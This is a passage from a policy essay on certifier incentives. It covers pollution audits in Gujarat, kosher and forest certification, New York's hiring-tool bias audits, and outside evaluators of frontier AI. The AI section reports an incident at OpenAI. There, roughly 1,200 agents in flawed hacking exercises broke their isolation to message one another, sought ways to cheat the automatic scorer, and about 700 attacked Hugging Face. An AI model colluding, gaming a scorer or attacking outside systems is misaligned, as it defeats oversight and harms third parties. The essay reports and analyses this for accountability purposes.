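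Duflo and colleagues also have some evidence on pay for accuracy, which began a year after the other changes. The pollution that auditors reported in the new system fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system when the pay rule began. This suggests that the rule made auditors more honest. But the estimate depends on assumptions about how reported pollution would otherwise have changed, and anything else that happened in the new system at the start of 2010 could have contributed to the jump.

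There is also tentative evidence that re-checks improve accuracy. After the colleges began re-checking plants under the old system, auditors whose work they had recently re-checked reported more accurately in other plants under that system, apparently because they realized that someone might check those plants too. Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the more accurate reporting, because firms that worked under both systems had the extra income in both but reported differently.

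In the first section's model, random assignment reduces the gain from pleasing a client (G), re-checks raise the chance of exposure (p), and well-paid work raises the future profit at stake (π). Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. Without re-checks, an assigned auditor could pocket the fee and take a bribe from the plant. Without random assignment, plants would still choose their auditors, so auditors would have a reason to be known for leniency even if their work were re-checked. And if assigned auditors were paid the old price, it would not cover the cost of the measurements.

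Gujarat's old rules already included two weaker reforms. An audit firm could serve a plant for no more than three years, and the regulator could remove dishonest auditors, yet false reports were common. Changing auditors does little to prevent false reports if each new auditor also needs to please the plant.

In the Gujarat experiment, assigned auditors became more accurate. This is also evidence against one worry about the US Senate's plan to assign credit raters, that guaranteed work would make certifiers careless. But the auditors knew that someone might re-check their readings within days, a much quicker test than waiting for bonds to default.

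### Emissions readings and judgments about AI safety

AI safety assessments would often lack the reliable second reading that made this experiment possible. The colleges could return to the same pipe, use the same method and get a number to compare with the auditor's. Pollution varies from day to day, but averaging many readings can separate chance variation from dishonesty.

Some AI tests come close to this. If a standard lists 1,000 dangerous requests and defines what counts as a refusal, a second evaluator can put the same requests to the same version of a model. There is no agreed way to measure other things, such as whether the tests covered the right dangers or whether a developer's plan for preventing misuse is good enough. Honest experts can disagree widely about these, just as Moody's and S&P disagreed about how mortgage defaults would be correlated.

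Inspectors can be lenient even when they use a measuring instrument. California's inspection combined an exhaust measurement with a visual check of the emissions equipment, and Hubbard found that inspectors could influence both, by warming up the engine before the measurement or by being forgiving in the visual check. In New York, a stricter numerical limit on unset indicators almost eliminated the effect of competition for newer cars. A government can tighten a numerical limit, but it is much harder to define precisely when a developer's plan is adequate.

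Random assignment and pooled payment, which some proposals would use for AI evaluators, remove the reason to please a client even when nobody can prove what the right answer was. A second evaluator could still check whether the first had run the required tests, examined the evidence and reported the results correctly, much as comparing gel purchases with implant production could have exposed PIP. On questions of judgment, though, a re-check can show only that two evaluators disagree.

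Paying for accuracy would be the hardest part to copy. Without a true reading to check against, the overseer could reward evaluators only for agreeing with a second evaluator. Each would then earn the most by predicting what the other was likely to say, and would have a reason not to report a danger that the other might miss.

Assigning evaluators would also be harder for AI. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when, like financial auditors, they need time to learn a client's business. An AI evaluator would need time to understand a developer's models and internal procedures, but a longer assignment would give the two more time to grow close. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than were needed, and any certified auditor could measure the same pollutants. If only a few evaluators could assess a particular danger, one assigned at random might lack the necessary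 skills.

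## Kosher food and forest certification

Competition sometimes rewards strict certifiers. Strong insurers, for example, went to a rating agency that was stricter than the incumbent. Kosher food in the United States is a larger example, with hundreds of competing certifiers and far less fraud than a century ago. Forest certification is more mixed. Two rival schemes tightened their written rules, but the certifiers that apply one of them differ widely in how many violations they report.

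### Kosher meat in the early twentieth century

Kosher food complies with Jewish dietary law. Kosher beef costs more than other beef, and shoppers cannot tell the two apart by looking, so a butcher can profit by selling ordinary beef as kosher. *Kosher* (Lytton, 2013) describes an American meat trade notorious for price-fixing, racketeering and even murder. In 1925 New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40 percent of the meat sold as kosher in the city was not kosher. Trade associations and consumer advocates put the share at 50 to 65 percent.

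In the Old World, local Jewish councils had controlled the kosher trade through exclusive, government-backed licenses. American communities had no such power. A single town might have several rival synagogues, and anyone who disliked one congregation's rulings could join another. Individual rabbis certified food to supplement their salaries, and the companies they certified paid them directly. By the late 1930s, the city and the state together had 16 full-time kosher inspectors for 18,000 food businesses in New York City, or one for every 1,125.

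Certifiers competed in this period too, so competition alone cannot explain why kosher certification later improved.

### The Orthodox Union's brand

Lytton (2014), in *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*, dates the improvement in kosher certification to the second half of the twentieth century, when demand grew for canned and packaged kosher food. Kosher meat is expensive to produce and tempting to fake because it needs a specially trained slaughterer and supervision from slaughter to sale. A factory making cake mix needs an initial inspection and then weekly to yearly visits. If a visit costs $500 and the factory makes 50,000 boxes between visits, certification adds one cent to each box, so cheating saves almost nothing. Some of the improvement therefore came from the change in products and would have happened regardless of who certified them.

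The Orthodox Union (OU), a membership organization for synagogues, took the lead. Rabbi Alexander Rosenberg, who began running its certification service in 1950, persuaded manufacturers that although kosher shoppers were few, most lived in large cities, where extra sales would win a product better shelf space. A marketing manager at Duncan Hines recalled that after OU certification, sales of its cake mix to ordinary shoppers rose 40 percent in two months. Between 1945 and 1970, the number of companies the OU certified grew from 37 to 475.

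Rosenberg promoted OU certification as stricter than that of freelance rabbis, who he argued lacked expertise and had a conflict of interest because companies paid them directly. OU inspectors received fixed salaries whether or not a product passed, and companies paid the central office. This removed inspectors' personal reason to be lenient, though the OU itself could still lose clients by being strict. Products certified by freelance rabbis often carried a generic letter K, while the OU used its own symbol so shoppers knew who had certified the product.

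By 1980 rivals were copying the OU, and the OU was changing in response to them. The large agencies now train their inspectors in food chemistry as well as Jewish law, forbid gifts from clients, and separate decisions about standards from the search for new business. These changes are the clearest benefit of competition in this market. More than 300 agencies certify kosher food in the United States, but five control over 80 percent of the market. Lytton thinks this concentration made it easier to agree on standards.

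### Why kosher certifiers check one another

The other main safeguard is that certifiers depend on each other. An ice cream maker may buy vanilla extract from a supplier that uses a different certifier. If the extract isn't kosher, neither is the ice cream, and the ice cream's certifier has wrongly approved it. That certifier therefore examines the other's standards and inspection routines, and can refuse to accept its certificates. Certifiers typically certify both ingredients and finished products, so each one checks its rivals and needs their approval.

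This gives clients a reason to want a strict certifier. Suppose a flavor maker sells $10 million of extract a year, 40 percent of it to food companies certified by the OU. A lenient certifier might save the flavor maker $50,000 a year in fees and factory changes. But if the OU rejected that certifier's approval, the flavor maker would lose $4 million in annual sales. New York drivers had no such reason to choose a strict garage, because a pass from any garage had the same legal effect.

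A scandal at one agency also makes shoppers doubt the others. In 1985 the agencies founded the Association of Kashrus Organizations (AKO), which sets common standards and alerts members to certifiers that fall below them. Ship classification societies have common rules too, but kosher agencies rely on each other's certificates, which gives them an extra reason to watch how their rivals apply the standards.

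Mutual dependence also has disadvantages. Agencies avoid public quarrels that would hurt the industry's image, which may protect a lax agency from criticism. Large agencies could reject certificates to keep out small competitors, and rivals have occasionally accused the OU of behaving like a monopolist. Others complain that the OU is needlessly strict and charges for certifying products that do not need certification.

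Something similar could happen in AI when one company builds a service on another company's model. The service's verifier would have a reason to check how carefully another verifier had assessed the model. But it would need to be able to reject the other's certificate, and a law that treated all licensed verifiers' certificates as equivalent might prevent that.

### Customers who notice mistakes

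More than 12 million Americans buy food because it is kosher, many of them for health, taste or food safety. Only 8 percent of these buyers, about a million people, are religious Jews who eat only kosher food, but they do most of the monitoring of kosher labels. They call an agency's hotline when a package labeled dairy-free lists milk among its ingredients, or when a symbol looks counterfeit. They also pass on warnings through synagogues and websites. The other buyers benefit from this monitoring.

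Each major kosher agency publishes several alerts a month about mislabeled products. Admitting these mistakes does an agency little harm because each one is small and customers take the admissions as a sign of honesty. Frequent small errors also give customers a record by which to judge an agency. A certifier of oil tankers could not keep its reputation if it reported several sinkings a month, and when failures are rare, the people who rely on a certifier have little evidence by which to judge it.

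Religious belief gives kosher inspectors another reason to be careful. Many observant Jews believe that eating nonkosher food, even by mistake, permanently harms the soul, and that causing another Jew to eat it is a grave sin. This motive does not depend on fees or competition, and few certifiers in other industries could reproduce it.

Limited evidence suggests that kosher certification is now reliable. The OU certifies about half a million products a year. Its legal department investigates some 500 cases of questionable use of its symbol and acts on about 50, or one for every 10,000 products. The OU compiled these figures itself, and they include only the cases it noticed. From 2005 to 2010, New York State's independent inspectors made more than 3,700 inspections at nearly 900 food factories. They found four violations and 16 lesser problems that led to warnings, or about one problem per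 185 inspections. This rate cannot be compared with the 40 percent estimated in 1925, which was for meat. In 2011 the state dismissed all but one of its kosher inspection staff to save money.

Kosher certifiers also have legal backing. Sigman describes three levels of enforcement, starting with private monitoring, followed by lawsuits under contract, tort and trademark law, and then state prosecution.

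Fraud still occurs in the meat trade. Lytton's *Scandal and Self-Correction in Kosher Food* describes how the owner of Doheny Glatt Kosher Meat Market, the largest seller of kosher meat in Los Angeles, smuggled repackaged meat of unknown origin into his shop. The supervisor from the Rabbinical Council of California (RCC) had unlocked the door for deliveries and left. The fraud came to light in March 2013, the day before Passover. Several restaurants then left the RCC for its rival Kehilla Kosher. To restore its reputation, the RCC asked the OU to audit its supervision at three restaurants, which the OU did for free.

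The restaurants were switching away from a certifier known for a lapse, while shipowners and drivers often switch to avoid a strict one. But restaurants left the RCC only after the fraud came out, and competition had not prevented it. The harm was also unusually easy to undo, because an emergency council of rabbis ruled that customers could presume the meat they had already bought was kosher.

Lytton contrasts kosher certification with private food-safety audits. One audit firm gave the Peanut Corporation of America a "superior" rating shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. Federal inspectors later found dead rodents and holes in the roof at its plants. Food companies pay for both kinds of inspection, so who pays cannot explain the difference. Kosher shoppers look for a particular agency's symbol, but few shoppers could name the firm that audited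 a factory's hygiene.

### Two forest schemes and their written rules

Shoppers cannot tell from a plank how loggers treated the forest it came from. Governments at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro failed to agree on a binding forest convention. *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007) explains that many environmental groups then turned to labels for well-managed forests. The most demanding of these is the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). The American Forest & Paper Association, the industry's trade body, responded with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). SFI now belongs to the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), an umbrella organization for many national schemes.

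FSC and SFI compete on their standards. A company that finds FSC too demanding can choose SFI, which gives both schemes a reason to loosen their rules. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, tested whether this happened by comparing the two schemes' American rules on 48 social and environmental issues from 2008 to 2016. They argue that earlier scholars disagreed about races to the bottom partly because they measured strictness differently, and they distinguish three measures of it.

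| Measure | What it asks | Result, 2008–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | How many of the 48 issues do the rules address? | Similar in both schemes and almost unchanged |
| Prescriptiveness | On what share of the issues are there mandatory requirements? | Rose in both, but more in the FSC |
| Performance level | How demanding is each requirement, such as the maximum size of a clearcut? | New FSC requirements were more likely to cost companies money, while many new SFI ones may benefit them |

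The FSC and SFI both have rules about old-growth forest, so they are equal in scope on that issue. But the FSC forbids companies to harvest the oldest trees, while SFI asks them to support conservation programs.

Neither scheme's rules became looser overall, which is evidence against a race to the bottom. The FSC's requirements grew faster, so the schemes did not converge. Judge-Lord and colleagues call this pattern "upwardly divergent". *A Multi-Level Approach for Assessing the Trends and Impacts* (Kadam, 2022) found that both schemes' standards had clear similarities with international protocols for sustainable forestry and were associated with better environmental outcomes, with some qualifications.

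It is less clear whether rivalry caused the rules to tighten. For instance, both schemes began to regulate carbon emissions in 2010, and Judge-Lord and colleagues cannot tell whether one was reacting to the other or both were responding to the same outside pressure.

A scheme can also lose clients by becoming stricter. In 2014 the FSC changed its standard to require companies to preserve at least 80 percent of the large undisturbed forests inside their certified areas. *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification* (Isman, 2024) found that Russian logging concessions with such forests then became less likely to join or stay in the FSC than those without them. It also found signs that the rule helped preserve undisturbed forest in the concessions that stayed. *Seeing the trees for the forest* (2022) reports that adoption of the FSC has stagnated worldwide and examines government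 policy and competition from other schemes as possible causes.

### Certifiers that share the FSC label

The FSC writes the standard and owns the label, but it does not audit forests itself. Each forest manager chooses and pays one of several certifiers, which audits the forest every year. ICIJ lists SGS among the companies in the environmental audit business. The reporters with the fictitious hip implant had approached SGS's Hungarian notified body.

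Shoppers see the same FSC label whichever certifier approved the forest, so a strict certifier cannot build a brand with them as the OU did, and a lax one also harms its rivals. In the earlier model, a certifier that issued a false certificate expected to gain 12 and lose 18. If a scandal loses the same amount of business but the loss is spread over everyone who uses the label, a certifier with 15 percent of the market expects to lose only 2.7. That is less than the gain of 12, so issuing the false certificate is profitable.

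An overseer can restore the missing penalty. Assurance Services International (ASI), which accredits the FSC's certifiers, inspects each of them at least once a year and can suspend them.

Isman measured how strictly the certifiers apply the FSC standard. Her data cover forests certified at any time from 2015 to 2019, in regions that account for a third of all FSC certificates. She counted the major violations reported in 3,810 annual audits. Managers must correct these violations to keep their certificates, and five in one audit lead to suspension. In three-quarters of the audits the certifier reported none. In simplified form, her model is

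violations reported = certifier's rigor × violations expected in that kind of forest + error

The second factor is needed because a strict certifier with well-run clients may report fewer violations than a lax one with badly run clients. It adjusts for recorded differences between forests, and a further correction allows for unrecorded reasons why poorly run forests might choose particular certifiers.

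Isman scored the rigor of seven large certifiers, setting the one with the largest market share at 1. The other six ranged from 0.56 to 1.54, so the strictest reported almost three times as many violations as the most lenient in comparable forests. Certifiers reported more than twice as many violations in the 3 percent of audits that ASI inspected as in the rest. They may be unusually thorough in inspected audits or careless in the others.

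Some of the differences between certifiers could be due to skill. Maletz and Tysiachniouk (2009) studied how differences in expertise affected how two large Russian forest companies applied the FSC standard. But two of the three most lenient certifiers in Isman's ranking were also the only certifiers that ASI suspended between 2010 and 2020, which supports reading her figures as a measure of laxity.

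### What leniency is worth to forest managers

Isman also surveyed forest managers about their fees, which averaged about $9,400, and estimated that the average manager would pay about $4,100 more a year for a certifier whose rigor score was 0.2 lower. Yet only about 3 percent of forests changed certifier in a given year. Staying with the same certifier was worth about $3,500 to a manager, almost as much as the lower rigor score.

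Under the FSC's transfer rule, a forest manager can switch certifiers only after correcting the major violations that the current certifier reported, so switching is less useful as a way to avoid correcting them. A certifier's leniency therefore matters most when a manager chooses a first certifier or has to replace a suspended one.

These results show that clients want leniency, but they don't show that competition made certifiers more lenient, because Isman's model treats each certifier's basic rigor as fixed. Market shares give little sign of a race to the bottom. The strictest and the most lenient of the large certifiers each had 15 percent of the market in 2015 and 16 percent in 2019. The $4,100 estimate is uncertain because it depends mainly on how managers' choices varied with the frequency of ASI's inspections, and the model assumes that managers could predict that frequency accurately.

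Since FSC certification is voluntary, stricter oversight can drive forests out of the scheme. Isman simulated this by removing certifiers from the market. Without the most lenient one, participation would fall by 6 percent, but total reported violations would rise by 2.5 percent. Without the three most lenient, participation would fall by 15 percent and reported violations would rise by 5 percent. If the FSC could raise its certifiers' minimum rigor directly, reported violations would rise by at most 12 percent. Beyond that point, the scheme would lose more reported violations from departing forests than it gained from stricter audits of the others. Compulsory certification would not have this problem, since clients could not leave.

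### Activists in place of attentive shoppers

In an FSC-commissioned survey of consumers in 33 countries, about half recognized the FSC label, and about a quarter said they would pay more for a product that carries it. Unlike kosher shoppers, consumers who care about the label cannot find a lapse by reading a package. Environmental groups do much of the checking for them. Greenpeace Nordic's *How Ikea Drives Destruction in the Boreal Forests* (2026) traced timber from clear-cut Swedish forests of high ecological value to sawmills linked to Ikea's suppliers, and argues that certification failed to protect such forests.

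Activists can force a certification scheme to respond. Speare-Cole (2026), in *Tree-mendous defeat for greenwashing*, reports that Friends of the Earth complained to Britain's advertising regulator about PEFC's claims for certified timber, after an investigation in Malaysia. PEFC's British arm agreed to revise the claims. Buyers may now get a more accurate description of the label, but this does not make any certifier stricter.

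Earthsight, an environmental investigations group, accuses FSC certifiers of missing even egregious breaches, and the FSC of failing to act against those certifiers. The second charge is too sweeping, because ASI excluded one large certifier from Brazil in 2011 and suspended another worldwide for a few months in 2016 and 2017. In June 2026 a further report questioned the certifiers' diligence. The FSC passed it to ASI for investigation and defended its system of audits and risk assessments (FSC 2026). FSC's *New public guidance from ASI on strengthening integrity in certification practices* describes advice that followed a 2024 analysis of certification in China. The advice covers auditors who give false information in job applications or hide conflicts of interest.

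Activists check certifiers less regularly than kosher shoppers do. A shopper can report a suspicious label with a phone call, but tracing timber from a forest to a shelf takes an investigation, so activists can examine only a few cases. Activists influence the rules more regularly, since environmental groups vote on the FSC's standards alongside the timber industry and representatives of forest communities. However, forest managers choose the certifiers that apply those standards. This may be why the written rules have become stricter while some certifiers remain lenient.

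## Existing audits and evaluations of AI systems

Outside checks on AI systems already exist in two markets. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission bias audits of the software they use to screen job applicants, and auditors there could have a great many clients. Separately, a few developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, voluntarily let outside groups evaluate their models.

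### What a bias audit in New York measures

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates and that substantially assists or replaces a person's decision to hire or promote them. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, and must post the audit publicly and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Employers who do not comply face civil penalties.

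The audit is mostly arithmetic. For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool puts forward, and then

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The city's rules require these figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 192 of 800 women, the rates are 30 and 24 percent, and the ratio for women is 0.8.

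The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 as long as it publishes the figure, although it may then face a discrimination suit. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The audit does not cover age or disability, or whether the tool picks good workers.

A fixed formula leaves an auditor little room to be lenient, but the choice of data can change the result. The vendor of a hiring tool may commission one audit for several employers and pool their records. Suppose two employers use the same tool:

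| | Men put forward | Women put forward | Ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 of 100 (60%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Employer B | 80 of 400 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 140 of 500 (28%) | 195 of 500 (39%) | 1.00 |

Taken separately, each employer's figures would raise a warning about women. In the pooled figures, women do better than men, but only because most of the women applied to the employer that accepted a larger share of its applicants. An auditor who pools the data has still followed the formula correctly.

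The employer or the vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The rules exclude auditors who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and those who work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The rules do not count the audit fee as a financial interest.

The employer has to publish the date of the latest audit and a summary with the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The full report and earlier audits can stay private, so an employer that dislikes one result could commission another audit on different data and post only the newer one. An employer that decides the law does not cover its tool publishes nothing, not even its reasons.

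### Few posted audits and weak enforcement

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers soon after New York City's Local Law 144 took effect. They found bias audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a posted audit is breaking the law, does not use automated hiring software, or has decided that its software falls outside the law. The paper calls this problem "null compliance."

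Nearly all the posted audits showed impact ratios above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest this may be because employers with worse results could stop using the tool or decide that the law did not apply to it. This would resemble an issuer publishing only its best credit rating. Another possible explanation is that the tools were reasonably even-handed.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that, among 32 companies, the department had found one case of possible non-compliance and the Comptroller's staff found 17. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized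 the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews.

According to the Comptroller's announcement, reprinted in 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants could hardly help, because they could not complain about screening software they did not know had been used, whereas kosher shoppers can check a food's label for certification.

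The department accepted most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. In January 2026 the law firm DLA Piper told the employers it advises that stricter enforcement might follow. In April *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* described stricter enforcement as still to come.

Neither Wright and colleagues nor the Comptroller's staff reran an auditor's calculations on the original data. Their findings show that many employers may have avoided the audit altogether, but provide little evidence on whether auditors compete by being lenient. An employer that can skip the audit at little risk has no need to look for a lenient auditor.

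### Who evaluates frontier models, and who pays

METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce, another nonprofit, studies model behavior such as deception, and the company Goodfire analyzes what happens inside a model as it runs. SecureBio tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, and the firm Irregular tests their hacking skills. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also test models.

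These groups have very few potential clients. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four of these companies gave it access to their best internal models, and each approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR's *Updates* lists ten reviews and tests of single companies from October 2025 to early November 2026, seven of Anthropic and three of OpenAI.

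An ordinary auditor with so few clients would find it hard to offend any of them. METR's funding protects it to some extent. It is funded by donations, accepts no money from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million. But it uses a large amount of free computing from the developers for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

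Other evaluators accept fees. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. This policy rules out fees that vary with whether the application passes, which one European notified body reportedly charged, but evaluators still have an interest in being hired again.

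The same document includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts at the time, which allowed an assessor to publish only after OpenAI had reviewed the text and approved it in writing. OpenAI treated both the assessor's results and the contract terms as confidential, so an assessor could not freely describe the conditions it worked under. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several assessors published critical technical work under these terms.

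According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside tests until recently often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Some of the worst behavior can appear earlier, while the developer is still training the model or using it internally, as in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

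OpenAI gave AI agents a series of hacking exercises, some of which were impossible because they contained errors. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Between 29 July and 16 August, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what had happened.

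METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits, roughly $67,000 for each day on site. The credits paid for agents running on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it dated the first unsanctioned message boards to May and its infrastructure remained under attack after 13 July. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI requested. The questions did not cover how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. METR could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down.

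OpenAI also selected the evidence, at least at first, providing about 285 transcripts that matched signs of an intrusion. METR noted in its drafts that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. METR then took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which each was written. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

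The news site TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) criticized the inquiry because the same company supplied the tool, provided the funding and was the subject. The point about funding is overstated, because the credits paid for computing and METR's donors paid its staff. The point about the tool is stronger, because about a tenth of the larger set of transcripts came from GPT-5.6 Sol itself. A version of the model therefore helped to investigate its own conduct, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher from Redwood, called the inquiry a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI to read the transcripts. Using another company's model would have avoided the conflict, but OpenAI would have had to let its confidential transcripts leave its systems.

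OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private report, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response.

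A footnote in METR's report is the most direct evidence so far of how a frontier evaluator can come under pressure from developers even when they don't pay it. METR writes that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that it was aware a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive claims, and a certifier intent on pleasing its client would be unlikely to publish such a footnote, but the pressure was still real. In the earlier model, G is the gain from giving way to a client, which for METR is continued access. Without it, METR could do much less with its donors' money.

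### METR staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and uses Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools.

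Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the METR team's conclusions. It can, however, require METR to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators, which include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

The first results came on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since rivals would want details of how a company speeds up its research.

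METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust, much as policyholders do with an insurer's private credit ratings. METR says that much of the redacted evidence allowed several interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access might have interpreted it differently, but outsiders cannot check METR's interpretation because they cannot see that evidence.

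METR did use its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. METR had been harsher in May, before it had staff inside the company, when it found that the corresponding section of an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). This was partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the level of risk.

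*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Auditors from TÜV Rheinland France grew close to PIP over years of visits, and sharing a workplace every day could have that effect sooner.

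Gyges wrote before METR's November reports, which address only part of this concern. The reports show that METR will contradict Anthropic in public, and the May review shows that it did so even when it depended on Anthropic for its next invitation. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement because it made its commitment voluntarily, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

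After Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. Under OpenAI's common framework, the assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

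METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will choose its own priorities within the agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.

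Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports this argument, stating that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI describes the program as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators.

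| Arrangement | Access | What the developer can do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts as of 2025 | By default, models meant for release, with deeper access where OpenAI judged it necessary | Withhold written approval to publish |
| METR's inquiry at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts | Redact non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Employee-like, six people | Redact some sensitive information, but not veto the report |
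| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks, a handful of models and selected internal tests | Request redactions, and bar any results on internal-only models |

The newer terms are better for the public than the 2025 contracts. Apollo and Transluce can both explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and its unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. However, Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal.

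OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff members in advance. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are reasonable concerns when people from outside the company get access to its systems. Evaluators are also targets for attackers, who in 2026 stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But OpenAI could also use its veto to keep out a known critic, and outsiders would find it hard to tell why someone was rejected.

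Goodfire is the least like a certifier. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its findings and will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If an evaluator's owners might one day sell it to the client, they have a reason to keep the client's goodwill, and rules about fees would not address that incentive.

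Evaluators also depend on the developer's employees, who know where the problems are. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job. It is not clear from the public record which account is right, but the dispute itself could make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

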